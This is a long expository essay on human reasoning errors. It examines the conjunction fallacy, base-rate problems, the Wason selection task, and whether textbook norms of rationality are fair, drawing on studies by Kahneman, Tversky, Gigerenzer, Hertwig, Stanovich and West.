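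The account also predicts that people will switch to a mathematical reading if an earlier question has already made use of the description. Hertwig and Gigerenzer first asked some students how well Linda matched their idea of a bank teller, a feminist and a feminist bank teller. A cooperative speaker doesn't ask the same thing twice, so "probable" in the next question should mean something other than a good match. The probability question itself was unchanged, but the share who broke the rule fell from 88% to 59%, and from 82% to 27% among students who thought aloud. However, of the 12 students in the last group who explained a correct ranking in terms of sets, only five mentioned that bank tellers include feminist bank tellers. The other seven gave the odd reason that nobody could be both a bank teller and a feminist.

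Asking about frequencies removes the word altogether. When 20 students estimated how many of 200 women like Linda were bank tellers, feminists, and both, none of them broke the rule. Kahneman and Tversky had credited such improvements to the mention of a definite number of people. Hertwig and Gigerenzer tested this explanation with another set of students:

| What the students estimated | Broke the rule |
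|---|---|
| How many of 200 women | 13% |
| How many of 200 women, after a description of Linda alone | 20% |
| How many women, with no total given | 16% |
| The probability for Linda, drawn by chance from 200 women | 67% |

Removing the total made little difference, but using the word "probability" brought back most of the errors, even when the problem mentioned the 200 women. This counts against Kahneman and Tversky's explanation, at least as they first stated it. The gap between 16% and 67% is too large to dismiss, even though the groups had only 23 to 25 students each.

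Some of the improvement comes from the response format rather than the word. Frequency questions usually ask for numbers, while the standard Linda problem asks for a ranking. In three studies with 460 participants, Hertwig and Valerie Chase had found that people break the rule about 30 percentage points less often when they estimate probabilities than when they rank them. Hertwig and Gigerenzer put the advantage of frequency estimates over probability rankings at about 70 points, so the response format accounts for nearly half of it.

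### What "and" means

Frequency questions don't remove every ambiguity. If you invite "friends and colleagues" to a party, you invite both groups, not just the colleagues who are also friends. Someone who reads "bank tellers and active feminists" this way will count every bank teller and every feminist. If 60 of the 100 women like Linda are feminists and one of the other 40 is a bank teller, the phrase covers 61 women on this reading, and a high estimate is correct.

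In Kahneman and Tversky's experiment, which asked about 1,000 women, one group estimated both the number of bank tellers and the number of feminist bank tellers, but the effect came from comparing two other groups that each made only one of these estimates. The contrast reading can't explain that difference, because the people who estimated the number of bank tellers never saw the longer phrase. Nor can a different reading of "probability", because the question didn't mention it. Hertwig, Benz and Krauss (2008), in *The conjunction fallacy and the many meanings of and*, asked 59 people how many of 100 women like Linda were "bank tellers and active feminists". Each person then shaded the matching area in a diagram of two overlapping circles. Fourteen shaded both circles entirely, and their average estimate was 59. The 45 who shaded only the overlap gave an average of 10, which did not differ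 significantly from the average of 7 that another group gave for bank tellers. Their reports are more believable than those in Dulany and Hilton's experiment because these people had made only one estimate and so had no inconsistency to explain away.

This ambiguity probably doesn't account for Kahneman and Tversky's result, which concerned medians. A minority of very high answers raises an average much more than a median. In the 2008 study, including the 14 people raised the median only from 5 to 7, whereas Kahneman and Tversky's medians differed by a factor of at least 2.5.

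*Do frequency representations eliminate conjunction effects* (2001), a joint study by Mellers, Hertwig and Kahneman, used the phrase "feminist bank tellers", which doesn't contain "and". Hertwig and colleagues' summary says that the conjunction effect persisted in two experiments that also asked about an unrelated group, such as high school teachers, and disappeared in one that didn't. Neither side could explain this pattern by how people read "and".

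### Tests that rule out the other readings

Researchers who think the fallacy is real have tried to write problems that rule out these readings. One method is to ask people to bet, because winning depends on what happens, however they interpret "probable". When Tversky and Kahneman asked which statement about Linda people would bet $10 on, 56% still chose the conjunction, compared with 89% in the standard version. *On the reality of the conjunction fallacy* (Sides, Osherson and colleagues, 2002) combined bets with statements that were unmistakably conjunctions. People made the error as often when betting as when judging probability.

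Bets can also be ambiguous. In the dice game described earlier, players may have thought they were betting on the number of reds and greens, in any order. Macdonald pointed out that two greens and four reds in six rolls (8.2%) are twice as likely as one green and four reds in five (4.1%), so on that reading the popular bet was the better one. However, the instructions said that the chosen sequence itself had to appear.

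Bonini, Tentori and Osherson (2004), in *A Different Conjunction Fallacy*, let people divide money among three bets: that one event would happen, that it would happen together with a second event, and that it would happen without the second. The instructions said that a combined bet paid only if both parts came true. Money on a combined bet would have had a better chance of winning on the single event, which wins in all the same cases and some others. Yet people put money on the combined bets 76% of the time. Some may have spread their money out of habit, as they would across horses in a race, but here that could only lower their chances. Violations were much less common under a more lenient test, which counted only cases where people put more money on a combined bet than on the single event.

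In *The conjunction fallacy*, Tentori, Bonini and Osherson (2004) dealt with several ambiguities at once. They told participants that Scandinavia has the greatest percentage of people with blond hair and blue eyes in Europe, although every combination of hair and eye color occurs there. Participants then imagined 100 Scandinavians chosen at random and said which group would be largest: those with blond hair, those with blond hair and blue eyes, or those with blond hair and without blue eyes. The problem is about numbers of people, not probability, and the last option discourages participants from taking "blond hair" to mean "blond hair but not blue eyes". Even so, 46% chose the people with blond hair and blue eyes. In follow-up questions, most participants also showed they understood that anyone with both features has blond hair.

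Hertwig and colleagues objected that asking people to choose or rank introduces an ambiguity that asking them for a number does not. Tentori and Crupi (2011), in *On the conjunction fallacy and the meaning of and, yet again*, replied with two experiments that used their opponents' procedure for checking how people read "and". The results contradicted their opponents' findings. Tentori and Crupi credit the critics with improving the experiments, but observe that researchers have controlled for each suspected misreading and none of these controls has made the effect disappear.

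### How much of the effect is left

For problems that ask people to choose or rank, the conversational account probably explains between a third and a half of the errors. Blocking the contrast in the "bank teller" statement cuts the error rate by a third, from 85% to 57%. In the Scandinavia problem, which has tighter controls, the rate is 46%, a little over half of the original 85%. The comparison is rough, because people may find blond hair and blue eyes less tempting than the Linda description, and because some people misread even the improved wordings. Dulany and Hilton's upper estimate for genuine fallacies, 38%, is not far from the 46%, although they were defending the conversational account.

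People make few errors when they estimate frequencies for both groups, but this may not be only because they stop misreading the question. The Scandinavia problem is also about numbers of people, and nearly half of the participants got it wrong. Writing down one figure for bank tellers and another for feminist bank tellers gives people a chance to notice that the second can't be larger, which they may never notice if they only choose the most fitting description.

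People make a similar error on a question that doesn't involve Linda, "probability" or "and". Hertwig and Gigerenzer asked people how many words in four pages of a novel, about 2,000 words, would be seven-letter words ending in "ing", or seven-letter words with "n" in the sixth position. Every seven-letter word ending in "ing" has "n" in the sixth position, so the first number can't be larger than the second. Among people who saw only one of the questions, the median estimate was 300 for "ing" and 50 for "n". When people answered both, the medians were 150 for "ing" and 250 for "n", and 26% gave the larger number to "ing". For people who saw only the "n" question, it is hard to find a conversational reading that excludes words ending in "ing", so they more likely failed to think of those words.

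## The case that the standard is wrong or asks too much

Some people understand a problem as the experimenter meant it and still give the "wrong" answer. Their defenders can argue that the experimenter scored the answer by a standard that doesn't apply to the question. They can also accept the standard but deny that people with limited time and memory should be expected to meet it.

### Cohen's argument from intuition

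In 1981 the philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen argued that no experiment could show ordinary people to be irrational. *Could Man Be an Irrational Animal?* (Stich, 1985) sets out and criticizes his argument. According to Cohen, theorists justify rules of reasoning by starting with intuitions, people's "immediate and untutored inclinations" to judge a particular inference good or bad. They then look for the simplest set of principles that agrees with most of these judgments. A few judgments may not fit, just as real gases don't quite obey the ideal gas laws. Philosophers call this method reflective equilibrium, and Cohen thought that norms of reasoning have no other foundation.

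A psychologist who wants to describe people's underlying ability to reason, which Cohen called their competence, has to start from the same intuitions as the theorists who set the norms, and idealize them in the same way. The description of how people can reason will therefore match the theory of how they should reason. If people had a different competence, they would have different intuitions, and theorists would have to revise the norms to fit. Cohen accepted that people make many mistakes, but he blamed these on inattention, poor memory and other things that interfere with a sound ability. Similarly, English speakers often produce ungrammatical sentences, but nobody concludes that they have learned the wrong rules of English.

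Stich uses the comparison with grammar against Cohen. French and Korean speakers have different linguistic competences, so people might also differ in their competence to reason, and only evidence can settle whether they do. If they differ, Cohen's method produces several sets of norms, and Cohen has to say which is correct. He could say that each person's norms are right for that person, but then a stupid inference counts as good whenever it fits the habits of the person making it. He could side with the majority, but then the majority could never be wrong, and Stich thinks it sometimes is. For example, an extreme result is usually partly due to luck, so the student with the top mark on one test will probably do a little worse on the next. Most people seem to overlook this, which makes their predictions less accurate.

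Stich and the psychologist Richard Nisbett had proposed a different account in 1980, in which someone who calls an inference bad is comparing it with the principles that experts in that kind of reasoning accept on reflection. This fits the way sensible people start to distrust an intuition when they learn that statisticians reject it. It also makes the experimental results less surprising, because nobody expects untrained people to do well in physics either.

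Cohen's argument seems to fail without the assumption that everyone shares the same competence. But Stich and Nisbett's account gives a clear answer only where the experts agree, and experts disagree about some of the best-known problems.

### Whether a single event has a probability

The claim that the conjunction rule doesn't apply to Linda depends on the frequentist view of probability described earlier. Gigerenzer (1991), in *How to Make Cognitive Illusions Disappear*, cites the frequentist mathematician Richard von Mises, who wrote that the probability of a single event "has no meaning at all for us". Gigerenzer accepts that people who choose "feminist bank teller" violate Bayesian theory, which treats probabilities as degrees of belief and applies them to single events.

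Gigerenzer makes the same argument about overconfidence. He and two colleagues gave 80 people general knowledge questions, such as whether Hyderabad or Islamabad has more inhabitants, and asked how confident they were in each answer. Their average confidence was 67%, but only 52% of the answers were right. After each set of 50 questions, the researchers also asked participants how many they thought they had got right. The average estimate was 52%, almost exactly correct. Gigerenzer argues that these people were not overconfident, because they distinguished their confidence in one answer from the frequency of right answers, as a frequentist would. A Bayesian would see a contradiction, because someone who is 67% sure of each of 50 answers should expect about 33 to be right, not 26.

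The frequentist argument that no probability rule governs judgments about single events works only if frequentism is true, and its popularity among statisticians doesn't establish that. People also have to act on single events, and inconsistent confidence can cost them money. Suppose you would pay $4 for a ticket worth $10 if Linda is a feminist bank teller, and would sell for $2 a ticket worth $10 if she is a bank teller. After both trades you are $2 down. If Linda is a feminist bank teller, the two payouts cancel. If she is a bank teller but not a feminist, you pay out $10 and collect nothing. If she isn't a bank teller, neither ticket pays. You lose at least $2 in every case. Answering a questionnaire doesn't commit anyone to such trades, but the example gives a reason to follow the conjunction rule for single events, even if frequentists wouldn't call the confidence involved a probability.

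### The cab problem and the medical test

Even those who apply probability to single events disagree about some of the textbook answers. In the version of the cab problem in *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981), a cab hits someone at night and drives off. 85% of the city's cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue. When the court tests the witness under the same circumstances, the witness identifies each color correctly 80% of the time. How likely is it that the cab was Blue?

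Most people say 80%. The textbook answer comes from Bayes's rule, which combines the evidence with how common each possibility was to begin with. Out of 100 such accidents, 15 would involve Blue cabs, and the witness would call 12 of those Blue. The other 85 would involve Green cabs, and the witness would mistakenly call 17 of those Blue. So the witness says "Blue" 29 times and is right 12 times:

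P(Blue, given the report) = (0.15 × 0.80) / (0.15 × 0.80 + 0.85 × 0.20) = 0.12 / 0.29 ≈ 0.41

The cab is more likely to be Green, despite the witness.

The same rule gives the textbook answer to the medical test problem described earlier, in which one person in 1,000 is ill and 5% of healthy people test positive. If the test detects every case, the probability that someone who tests positive is ill is 0.001 / (0.001 + 0.999 × 0.05), or just under 0.02. When researchers put this question to 60 students and doctors at Harvard Medical School in 1978, almost half said 95% and only 11 said 2%.

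The philosopher Isaac Levi argued in 1983 that Kahneman and Tversky, not their participants, had committed the base-rate fallacy. In the cab problem, 15% is the Blue share of the city's cabs, but the calculation requires the Blue share of cabs in accidents like this one. The two are equal only if both companies' cabs have such accidents at the same rate, and the problem doesn't give those rates. If each Blue cab were twice as likely as a Green one to be in such an accident, the probability that the cab was Blue would rise from 41% to 59%. If it were between five and six times as likely, the starting odds would be about even and the common answer of 80% would be right.

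So 41% does depend on an unstated assumption, but people who answer 80% don't seem to do so for Levi's reason. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the witness, almost everyone answered 15%, so people were willing to apply the city-wide figure to a cab in an accident and set it aside only when they had a witness to rely on. In another version, the companies are the same size but Green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents, and the median answer fell to 60%. Tversky and Kahneman argue that people use a base rate when it suggests a cause, such as reckless Green drivers. Levi's objection gives a reason to treat this version differently from the original, because only this one includes a figure for accidents.

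The psychologist Michael Birnbaum questioned the other number in the problem, the witness's 80% accuracy. A witness has to decide how blue a cab must look before calling it Blue, and may want stronger evidence in a city with few Blue cabs. Suppose the court tested the witness on equal numbers of each color, and on the street the witness tries to make as few mistakes as possible. On a standard model of perception, the witness would then call about 43% of Blue cabs and 3% of Green cabs Blue, and a report of "Blue" would be right about 71% of the time. Bayes's rule still applies, but with different numbers. In the problem, the court tested the witness under the same circumstances as on the night of the accident, but it is unclear whether these included the same mix of cabs.

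For the medical test, Gigerenzer points out that 1 in 1,000 is the right starting point only for a person chosen at random. Doctors mostly test people who have symptoms. If half of those tested had the disease, the chance that a positive result was correct would be 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.05), or about 95%, which is the most common answer. People are told to assume they know nothing about the patient's symptoms, but whoever ordered the test presumably had a reason to order it.

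Leda Cosmides and John Tooby rewrote the problem to fill these gaps. They said that the test detected every case and that a lottery had selected the people tested, and they gave all the figures as numbers of people. The share of Stanford students who got the textbook answer rose from 12% to 76%. It reached 92% when students also marked the sick people and the positive tests on a grid of 100 squares. Cosmides and Tooby tried many other versions and found that supplying the missing information accounted for less of the improvement than the switch to frequencies. Most of the students who got the original wrong therefore probably hadn't noticed that it lacked information, so the omission doesn't excuse their answers. Gigerenzer sees the result as evidence that the mind works with frequencies, though numbers of people also make the arithmetic easier.

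Random selection mattered more in the problem about engineers and lawyers. The original instructions said that the descriptions had been chosen at random, but Gigerenzer and his colleagues had participants draw them blindly from an urn. Participants' answers were then closer to what Bayes's rule gives than to what they would be if the base rate were ignored. Guessing someone's profession is a familiar game from television, where producers pick the contestants, so the base rates of professions are a poor guide there.

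A more general difficulty is that one case belongs to many groups. The cab is one of the city's cabs, one of those out at night and one of those whose drivers flee accidents. According to *Probabilistic fallacies* (1996), people who don't use base rates as experimenters do may often have a different group in mind. Gigerenzer (2001) criticizes "content-blind" norms, which researchers impose without considering what a problem is about. In one of his examples, a parent lives in a jungle where, in 100 years, a crocodile has killed one child in the river and a dozen children have died falling from trees. Yesterday a crocodile ate the neighbor's child. Updating the count gives two deaths against twelve, so the river still looks safer. But a sensible parent would suspect that crocodiles have moved in and that the old record no longer applies.

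### Choosing the most informative card

In 1994 the psychologists Mike Oaksford and Nick Chater proposed a new standard for Wason's selection task, based on the idea that people treat the cards as a sample. By this standard, the best cards to turn over are those likely to reveal the most about whether the rule holds in general.

Their model compares two hypotheses that start out equally likely. Either every card with an A has a 3, or letters and numbers are unrelated. If one hypothesis has probability p, the uncertainty in bits is −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂ (1 − p), which is 1 when the two are equally likely and 0 when one is certain. A card's expected information gain is how much turning it over should reduce the uncertainty on average.

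Suppose that 10% of cards have an A, and that 10% of the cards without an A have a 3. If the rule holds, 10 cards in 100 have both an A and a 3, and another 9 have a 3 without an A. So 10 of the 19 cards with a 3, or 53%, have an A on the back. If letters and numbers are unrelated, 10% of the cards with a 3 have an A on the back. Finding an A behind the 3 therefore raises the probability of the rule from 50% to 84%, and finding another letter lowers it to 34%. An A has a 31% chance of turning up and would leave 0.63 bits of uncertainty, while another letter has a 69% chance and would leave 0.93 bits. The average is 0.84 bits, down from 1 bit before turning the card, so the expected gain is 0.16 bits.

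An A behind the 7 would disprove the rule at once, but there is only a 5% chance of finding one. Otherwise the probability of the rule barely moves, from 50% to 53%. The expected gain is just 0.05 bits. The results change if As and 3s are common:

| Card | Gain in bits, with both figures at 10% | Gain in bits, with both figures at 50% |
|---|---|---|
| A | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| 3 | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| 7 | 0.05 | 0.31 |
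| D | 0 | 0 |

The best pair is A and 3, the popular choice, when As and 3s are rare, and A and 7, the textbook answer, when they are common. Oaksford and Chater argued that people assume rarity because the things mentioned in everyday rules are usually rare. To find out whether a mushroom causes a rash, you would question people who ate it and people with the rash, rather than everyone without a rash in the hope of finding someone who had eaten it.

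The model explains why people choose the 3 more often than the 7, but it also predicts that they will switch to the 7 when told that As and 3s are common. Klaus Oberauer and colleagues tested this kind of prediction in 1999 and found that information about frequencies strongly affected people's probability estimates but not which cards they chose.

Treating the cards as a sample is better understood as interpreting the task differently than as following a different norm. If the question is only whether the rule is true of the four cards on the table, the A and the 7 are the only pair that can remove all uncertainty. A person would then choose the same cards whether they used logic or information gain, so the disagreement is about what the question was. In one experiment that Stich describes, students were asked whether a rule was true "for these cards", and only five of 128 answered correctly.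 Those who treated the cards as a sample had to disregard the wording of the instructions.

### What to expect of a limited reasoner

Even a norm that fits the question may be too demanding. Allott (2007), in *Pragmatics & Rationality*, takes from the economist Herbert Simon and the philosopher Christopher Cherniak the idea that people have limited time and resources for computation. For example, one norm requires a person's beliefs to be consistent. Checking 100 separate beliefs with a truth table means going through 2¹⁰⁰ combinations of true and false, which would take about 40 trillion years at a billion combinations a second. Cleverer methods are often faster, but nobody can check everything they believe. Stich wrote in 1990 that it is perverse to fault people for not using a strategy that "requires a brain the size of a blimp". Simon proposed that people instead "satisfice", taking the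 first option that is good enough.

The defense that the standard demands more than a human brain can compute works better for some problems than for others. It may well apply to keeping all your beliefs consistent, but it doesn't apply to seeing that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller.

Resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths helped to develop, makes the idea more precise. It defines the best way of thinking as the one that gives the best results after accounting for the time and effort it takes. Another minute of thought is worthwhile only if the improvement in your chance of being right, multiplied by the value of being right, is greater than the value of the time and effort spent.

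Suppose Maria and Tom both glance at the medical test problem and feel inclined to say 95%. For each of them, a right answer is worth $10 and a minute of thought costs $1. Maria has studied statistics, so a minute would raise her chance of being right from 10% to 90%, which is worth $8. Tom hasn't, so a minute would raise his chance only from 10% to 15%, which is worth 50 cents. If both say 95% immediately, only Maria has made a mistake by this standard. If a right answer were worth $1,000, Tom's minute would be worth $50, and he should take it too.

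Tom's answer is still false, because a positive test does not make the disease 95% likely. The calculation shows only that he was right not to spend longer on the question. The normative answer is the same for both of them, but the prescriptive standard differs.

If people make errors mainly to save effort, higher stakes should remove many of them. But as described earlier, payment reduces conjunction errors only slightly. A defender of the theory could reply that people don't expect further thought to help, since their first answer seems right. That is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to test. If researchers can decide how much effort thinking took and how much people expected it to help after seeing the answers, they can make almost any answer look optimal, so they need to measure both independently.

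Some philosophers have also argued that natural selection must have given people rational ways of thinking, because true beliefs help animals survive. Stich replies that selection can favor a habit that produces mostly false beliefs. In an experiment he cites, rats that fell ill from radiation after eating a distinctive food avoided that food afterwards, even when the illness came hours later. In the wild, most illnesses may have nothing to do with food, so a rat that blames the food may usually be wrong. But if missing a meal does 1 unit of harm and poisoning does 100, avoiding the food is better whenever the chance that it is poisonous exceeds 1%. A habit can also fail outside the conditions in which it evolved. One species of toad learns after a single try not to eat a noxious millipede, yet will keep swallowing metal pellets rolled past it until it is full.

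### Challenging norms only when people fail them

Stanovich and West complain that critics question a norm only when most people violate it, and that the replacement the critics propose always favors the most common answer. They therefore suspect the critics of deriving how people ought to reason from how they do reason.

Gigerenzer would readily accept part of this charge. He has pointed out that mathematicians once changed their equations when these conflicted with the judgment of reasonable people. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The prize is $2 if that happens on the first toss, $4 on the second, $8 on the third, and so on. Each possibility adds $1 to the average prize (½ × $2, ¼ × $4, and so on), so the average is infinite, yet no sensible person would pay a fortune to play. This refusal exposed a fault in the norm of judging a gamble by its average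 prize. Daniel Bernoulli concluded in 1738 that the value of money to a person doesn't grow in proportion to the amount, and this idea became part of expected utility theory.

A surprising result is also a natural reason to check a norm, just as a surprisingly large restaurant bill is a reason to check the addition. An error found this way is still an error. But someone who checks only the large bills will find overcharges and miss undercharges. Similarly, critics who examine only the norms that people violate may be right each time and still form too favorable a picture of human reasoning.

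The charge doesn't fit every critic. Okasha (2001), in *Bayes, Levi, and the taxicabs*, argues that Stanovich and West misunderstood Levi, who wasn't trying to bring the norm closer to what people do when he rejected the standard answer. The version of the cab problem with accident figures supports Okasha. Levi's objection to using the city-wide share of cabs doesn't apply to that version, so the right answer is still 41%, but the median answer was 60%.

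## Using individual differences to test the explanations

Most arguments so far concern the answer most people give. But on almost every one of these problems, some people without special training give the textbook answer, and Stanovich and West wanted to know who they are. In studies from 1998 and 1999, which they brought together in their 2000 article, they gave hundreds of university students many of the classic problems along with measures of ability and thinking style. They hoped that seeing who solved which problems would make some explanations of the wrong answers harder to defend.

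### What each explanation predicts

The explanations lead to different expectations about the same set of scores:

- If wrong answers are performance errors, errors on different problems should be unrelated.
- If they come from computational limitations, people with more cognitive ability should give the textbook answer more often.
- If the experimenters used the wrong norm, abler people should not favor the textbook answer, and they may avoid it.
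- If the wrong answers rest on a reasonable alternative construal, abler people should adopt that construal at least as often as others do.
- If people are systematically irrational, errors on different problems should still go together after one allows for differences in ability.

The method can cast doubt on a textbook answer without showing whether the norm is wrong or people have reasonably interpreted the problem in a different way. Both explanations lead to much the same prediction.

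Stanovich and West usually measured ability by total score on the SAT, a three-hour test of verbal and mathematical reasoning that American universities use in admissions. In some studies the university would not release the scores, so students reported their own. This seems to have introduced little error. In one study the reported scores averaged 1,107 out of 1,600, the same as the university's average. They also correlated with a vocabulary test (.49) about as strongly as verified scores had in earlier research (.51).

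### Errors that go together

Besides the selection task, the students worked on seven other kinds of problem. In one, they judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises when the logic conflicted with their beliefs. For example, "all mammals walk" and "whales are mammals" imply "whales walk", although whales don't. In another, they advised a couple choosing between a Volvo and a Saab. A survey of many owners slightly favored the Volvo, but a friend of the couple had owned a Volvo and was furious about it.

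In a third task, participants judged whether two things are related. Suppose 50 couples lived together before marrying and had successful marriages, 50 lived together and divorced, 50 lived apart and had successful marriages, and 100 lived apart and divorced. Half of the couples who lived together had successful marriages, compared with a third of those who lived apart, so living together is weakly linked to success. People tend to neglect the number of couples who lived apart and divorced, although they need it to work out the success rate for couples who lived apart.

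In two studies, scores on different tasks correlated between .25 and .40. If every error were a passing lapse, these correlations would be close to zero. Luck affects scores on any short task and lowers the correlations between them, so the underlying correlations are probably stronger.

Some wrong answers may still be lapses, but not all of them can be. *The Economist* similarly defended economic theory in 1998, writing that rational people make mistakes but don't "keep making the same mistake over and over again". Many of these students apparently did keep making the same mistakes. A student who is always careless would also err on many tasks, but a lasting habit of carelessness is different from the momentary slips that defenders of human rationality have in mind.

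### How strongly ability matters

About 180 students took part in the first experiment and about 530 in the second. The table shows how strongly performance on each task correlated with SAT scores.

| Task | First experiment | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Judging logic against belief | .47 | .41 |
| Selection task | .39 | not used |
| Evaluating arguments without regard to one's own opinion | .36 | .37 |
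| Relying on statistics over a vivid single case | .35 | .38 |
| Judging whether two things are related | not used | .24 |
| Testing an idea by changing one thing at a time | not used | .22 |
| Not blaming a decision more because a better result is easy to imagine | not used | .21 |
| Not judging a decision by how it turned out | not used | .17 |
| All seven tasks combined | not used | .55 |

Students with higher scores did better on every task, as the computational explanation predicts, but the correlations are moderate at best. The square of a correlation is the share of variation in one score that is associated with variation in the other. That share is about 30% for the combined score and only 3% for the weakest task. In their later summary, Stanovich and West reported that correlations for problems in probability and scientific reasoning usually range from .20 to .35, and concluded that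 intelligence is "no inoculation against many of the sources of irrational thought".

Limited capacity therefore excuses fewer people than an Apologist might hope. On each of these tasks, some students of below-average ability for the university gave the textbook answer. Most of their classmates presumably could have done so too, which makes the textbook answer a fair prescriptive standard for them. Stanovich and West thought that only a few students with the very lowest scores needed a different standard. They also acknowledged that students are a select group. A sample of the whole population would include more people for whom the problems are too hard, and its wider range of ability would probably produce stronger correlations.

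### The understanding/acceptance principle

The correlations with ability also bear on whether the textbook answers are correct. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky supplied the idea in 1974, in a study of a problem that the economist Maurice Allais had devised two decades earlier. In its classic form there are 100 lottery tickets, and you choose between two lotteries, twice:

| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
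|---|---|---|---|
| First choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| First choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, safe | $1 million | $1 million | nothing |
| Second choice, risky | nothing | $5 million | nothing |

Many people take the safe lottery in the first choice and the risky one in the second. This violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory, under which an outcome that is the same for both options should not affect the decision. Within each choice, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever lottery you take. Without that column, the two choices are identical. The statistician Leonard Savage made the popular choices when Allais first showed him such problems, then decided he had made a mistake and changed his choices. Allais thought the popular choices were reasonable, because only the first choice offers the certainty of becoming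 a millionaire.

The choices alone don't show whether people reject the axiom or don't understand it. Slovic and Tversky proposed that the better people understand a valid axiom, the readier they should be to accept it. They explained Allais's and Savage's arguments to 29 people who had made choices of this kind, then let them choose again. Violating the axiom remained the most common pattern, and people found Allais's argument at least as convincing as Savage's. A much later experiment with 147 people and real payments had a similar result, with about 41% violating the axiom both before and after they read an argument against their first choices. By Slovic and Tversky's test, these results count against the axiom on this problem.

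Stanovich and West call the idea behind this test the understanding/acceptance principle. Researchers can apply it by improving people's understanding, as Slovic and Tversky did. They can also compare people with different ability scores, who are likely to differ in how well they understand a problem. If mostly people with a shallow grasp of the question depart from the textbook answer, their responses give no reason to revise it. If those who understand the question best also depart from the textbook answer, or do so more often than others, that answer becomes doubtful.

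The comparison relies on Charles Spearman's 1904 finding that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, even when the tests have little in common. Psychologists call this the positive manifold, and a century of research has found hardly any exceptions. Nobody disputes which answers are correct on a vocabulary test, so if people with large vocabularies also tend to give a particular answer to a disputed reasoning problem, the positive manifold suggests that this answer is correct. If they tend not to give the answer that researchers have marked as correct, this suggests that the researchers have marked the wrong one, just as a teacher would check the marking scheme if the best students in the class all missed the same easy question.

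Several critics of the textbook answers had already argued in this way. Jonathan Cohen pointed out in 1982 that people who revise their beliefs less than Bayes's rule requires don't score lower on tests of ability, and concluded that their caution is no defect. David Funder cited a study of quiz games, in which people tend to rate the questioner as more knowledgeable than the contestant, forgetting that the questioner chose the topics. Those who did this most were more intelligent and better adjusted, and Funder took this as a sign that the judgment comes from a generally useful habit. Norman Wetherick, a long-standing critic of the selection task, wrote in 1971 that the problem would deserve investigation if people who chose the not-Q card were more intelligent, but that there was no evidence they were. These critics had relied on the principle themselves, so they could hardly dismiss it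 when later results went against them.

### Linda, the cards and the disease

Wetherick's evidence dates from 1998. One version of the selection task used a rule about travel destinations that, like Wason's original rule, describes how things are. Two others used rules about what people must do. One set a minimum age for drinking beer, and the other required a manager named Jones to approve any sale over $30. In the table, the effect size is the difference between the two groups' average SAT scores divided by the typical spread of scores within a group.

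| Rule | Gave the textbook answer | Their average SAT | Average SAT of the others | Effect size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel destinations | 17 of 214 | 1,270 | 1,187 | .815 |
| Drinking age | 143 of 215 | 1,206 | 1,170 | .347 |
| Approval of sales | 127 of 214 | 1,198 | 1,189 | .088 |

Only 17 students solved the destination problem, and they had much higher scores than the rest. The gap is unlikely to be due to chance, but with so few solvers, the data are compatible with a gap of anywhere from about .3 to 1.3.

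The result fits poorly with Oaksford and Chater's account, on which P and Q is the best choice for somebody who treats the cards as a sample. The 97 students who made that choice averaged 1,195, which is 75 points below those who chose P and not-Q. If treating the cards as a sample were the more intelligent reading, one would expect them to have scored higher. Stanovich and West also suggest that people may sometimes fall back on the inductive reading because the deductive problem is too hard for them.

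Of 150 students given the eight-statement version of the Linda problem, 121 (80.7%) committed the conjunction fallacy by ranking "feminist bank teller" as more probable than "bank teller." They averaged 82 points lower on the SAT than the 29 who avoided the fallacy, an effect size of .746. With a gap of that size, a randomly chosen student who avoided the fallacy would outscore a randomly chosen student who committed it about 70% of the time.

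On the conversational account, people who commit the fallacy are inferring what a cooperative speaker would mean. This takes some skill, so we might expect them to be at least as able as the rest, but on average they were less able. Some able students may still have read "bank teller" as excluding feminists, since an average over 121 people is compatible with many exceptions. The skill of following a conversation may also differ from the skills the SAT measures, as Stanovich and West themselves later argued.

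When they asked the question in terms of frequencies, fewer students erred, as in other experiments, and the difference in ability shrank markedly or disappeared. If the frequency wording works as Kahneman and Tversky thought, by making the overlap between the groups easier to see, it should mainly help the weaker students. If it works by removing an ambiguity, one still has to explain why the stronger students more often settled on the experimenters' reading of the ambiguous question.

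The disease problem followed the same pattern. Unlike Tversky and Kahneman, Stanovich and West showed both versions to the same students. Most chose consistently, and those who did had significantly higher scores than those who switched with the wording. Other researchers had found that framing effects also shrink when people must take more time or give reasons, and are smaller in people with a high need for cognition, meaning people who enjoy thinking hard. These results show both forms of the understanding/acceptance principle and support the view that the two versions should get the same answer.

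However, the link with ability doesn't hold for all framing problems. On some of the others that Stanovich and West tried, abler students were just as likely as other students to be swayed by the wording. Showing students both versions also lets them spot that the programs are the same, so the link may reflect who notices this rather than who is immune to wording in ordinary life.

### When abler people reject the textbook answer

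The method does not always favor the textbook answer, and it would be of little use if it did. Stanovich and West presented the medical test problem as a test for AIDS. They counted answers below 10% as Bayesian, since the textbook answer is about 2%, and answers above 90% as relying on the test result alone. The students who answered above 90% had higher SAT scores than those who answered below 10%.

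The high scorers did use statistics on other problems. On problems like the one about the Volvo, where the statistics are relevant to what causes the outcome, the students who had answered above 90% on the medical test relied on statistics the most, and the supposedly Bayesian group relied on them the least. Stanovich and West suspected that many in the supposedly Bayesian group had not reasoned in a Bayesian way. This is quite plausible, because a student who merely repeated the figure of one in 1,000 would have answered 0.1% and been scored as Bayesian.

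On the cab problem, students who answered above 70%, and so followed the witness, scored higher on ability and need for cognition than students who answered near the textbook figure of 41%. Stanovich and West then explained the textbook reasoning to students, as Slovic and Tversky had done with the independence axiom. This moved few answers toward the Bayesian one on either problem. Both tests of the principle therefore gave some support to Levi, Birnbaum and the other critics of these problems.

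A change of wording weakened the case, at least for the medical problem. The original question said the test had a "false positive rate of 5 percent". When Stanovich and West removed that term, the pattern partly reversed. The original question explained the term, but a hasty reader could still take it to mean that 5% of positive results are false. On that reading, 95% is the right answer and no base rate is needed. So the able students who answered 95% may have reasoned correctly from a misunderstood phrase, in which case their answers aren't evidence against using Bayes's rule here.

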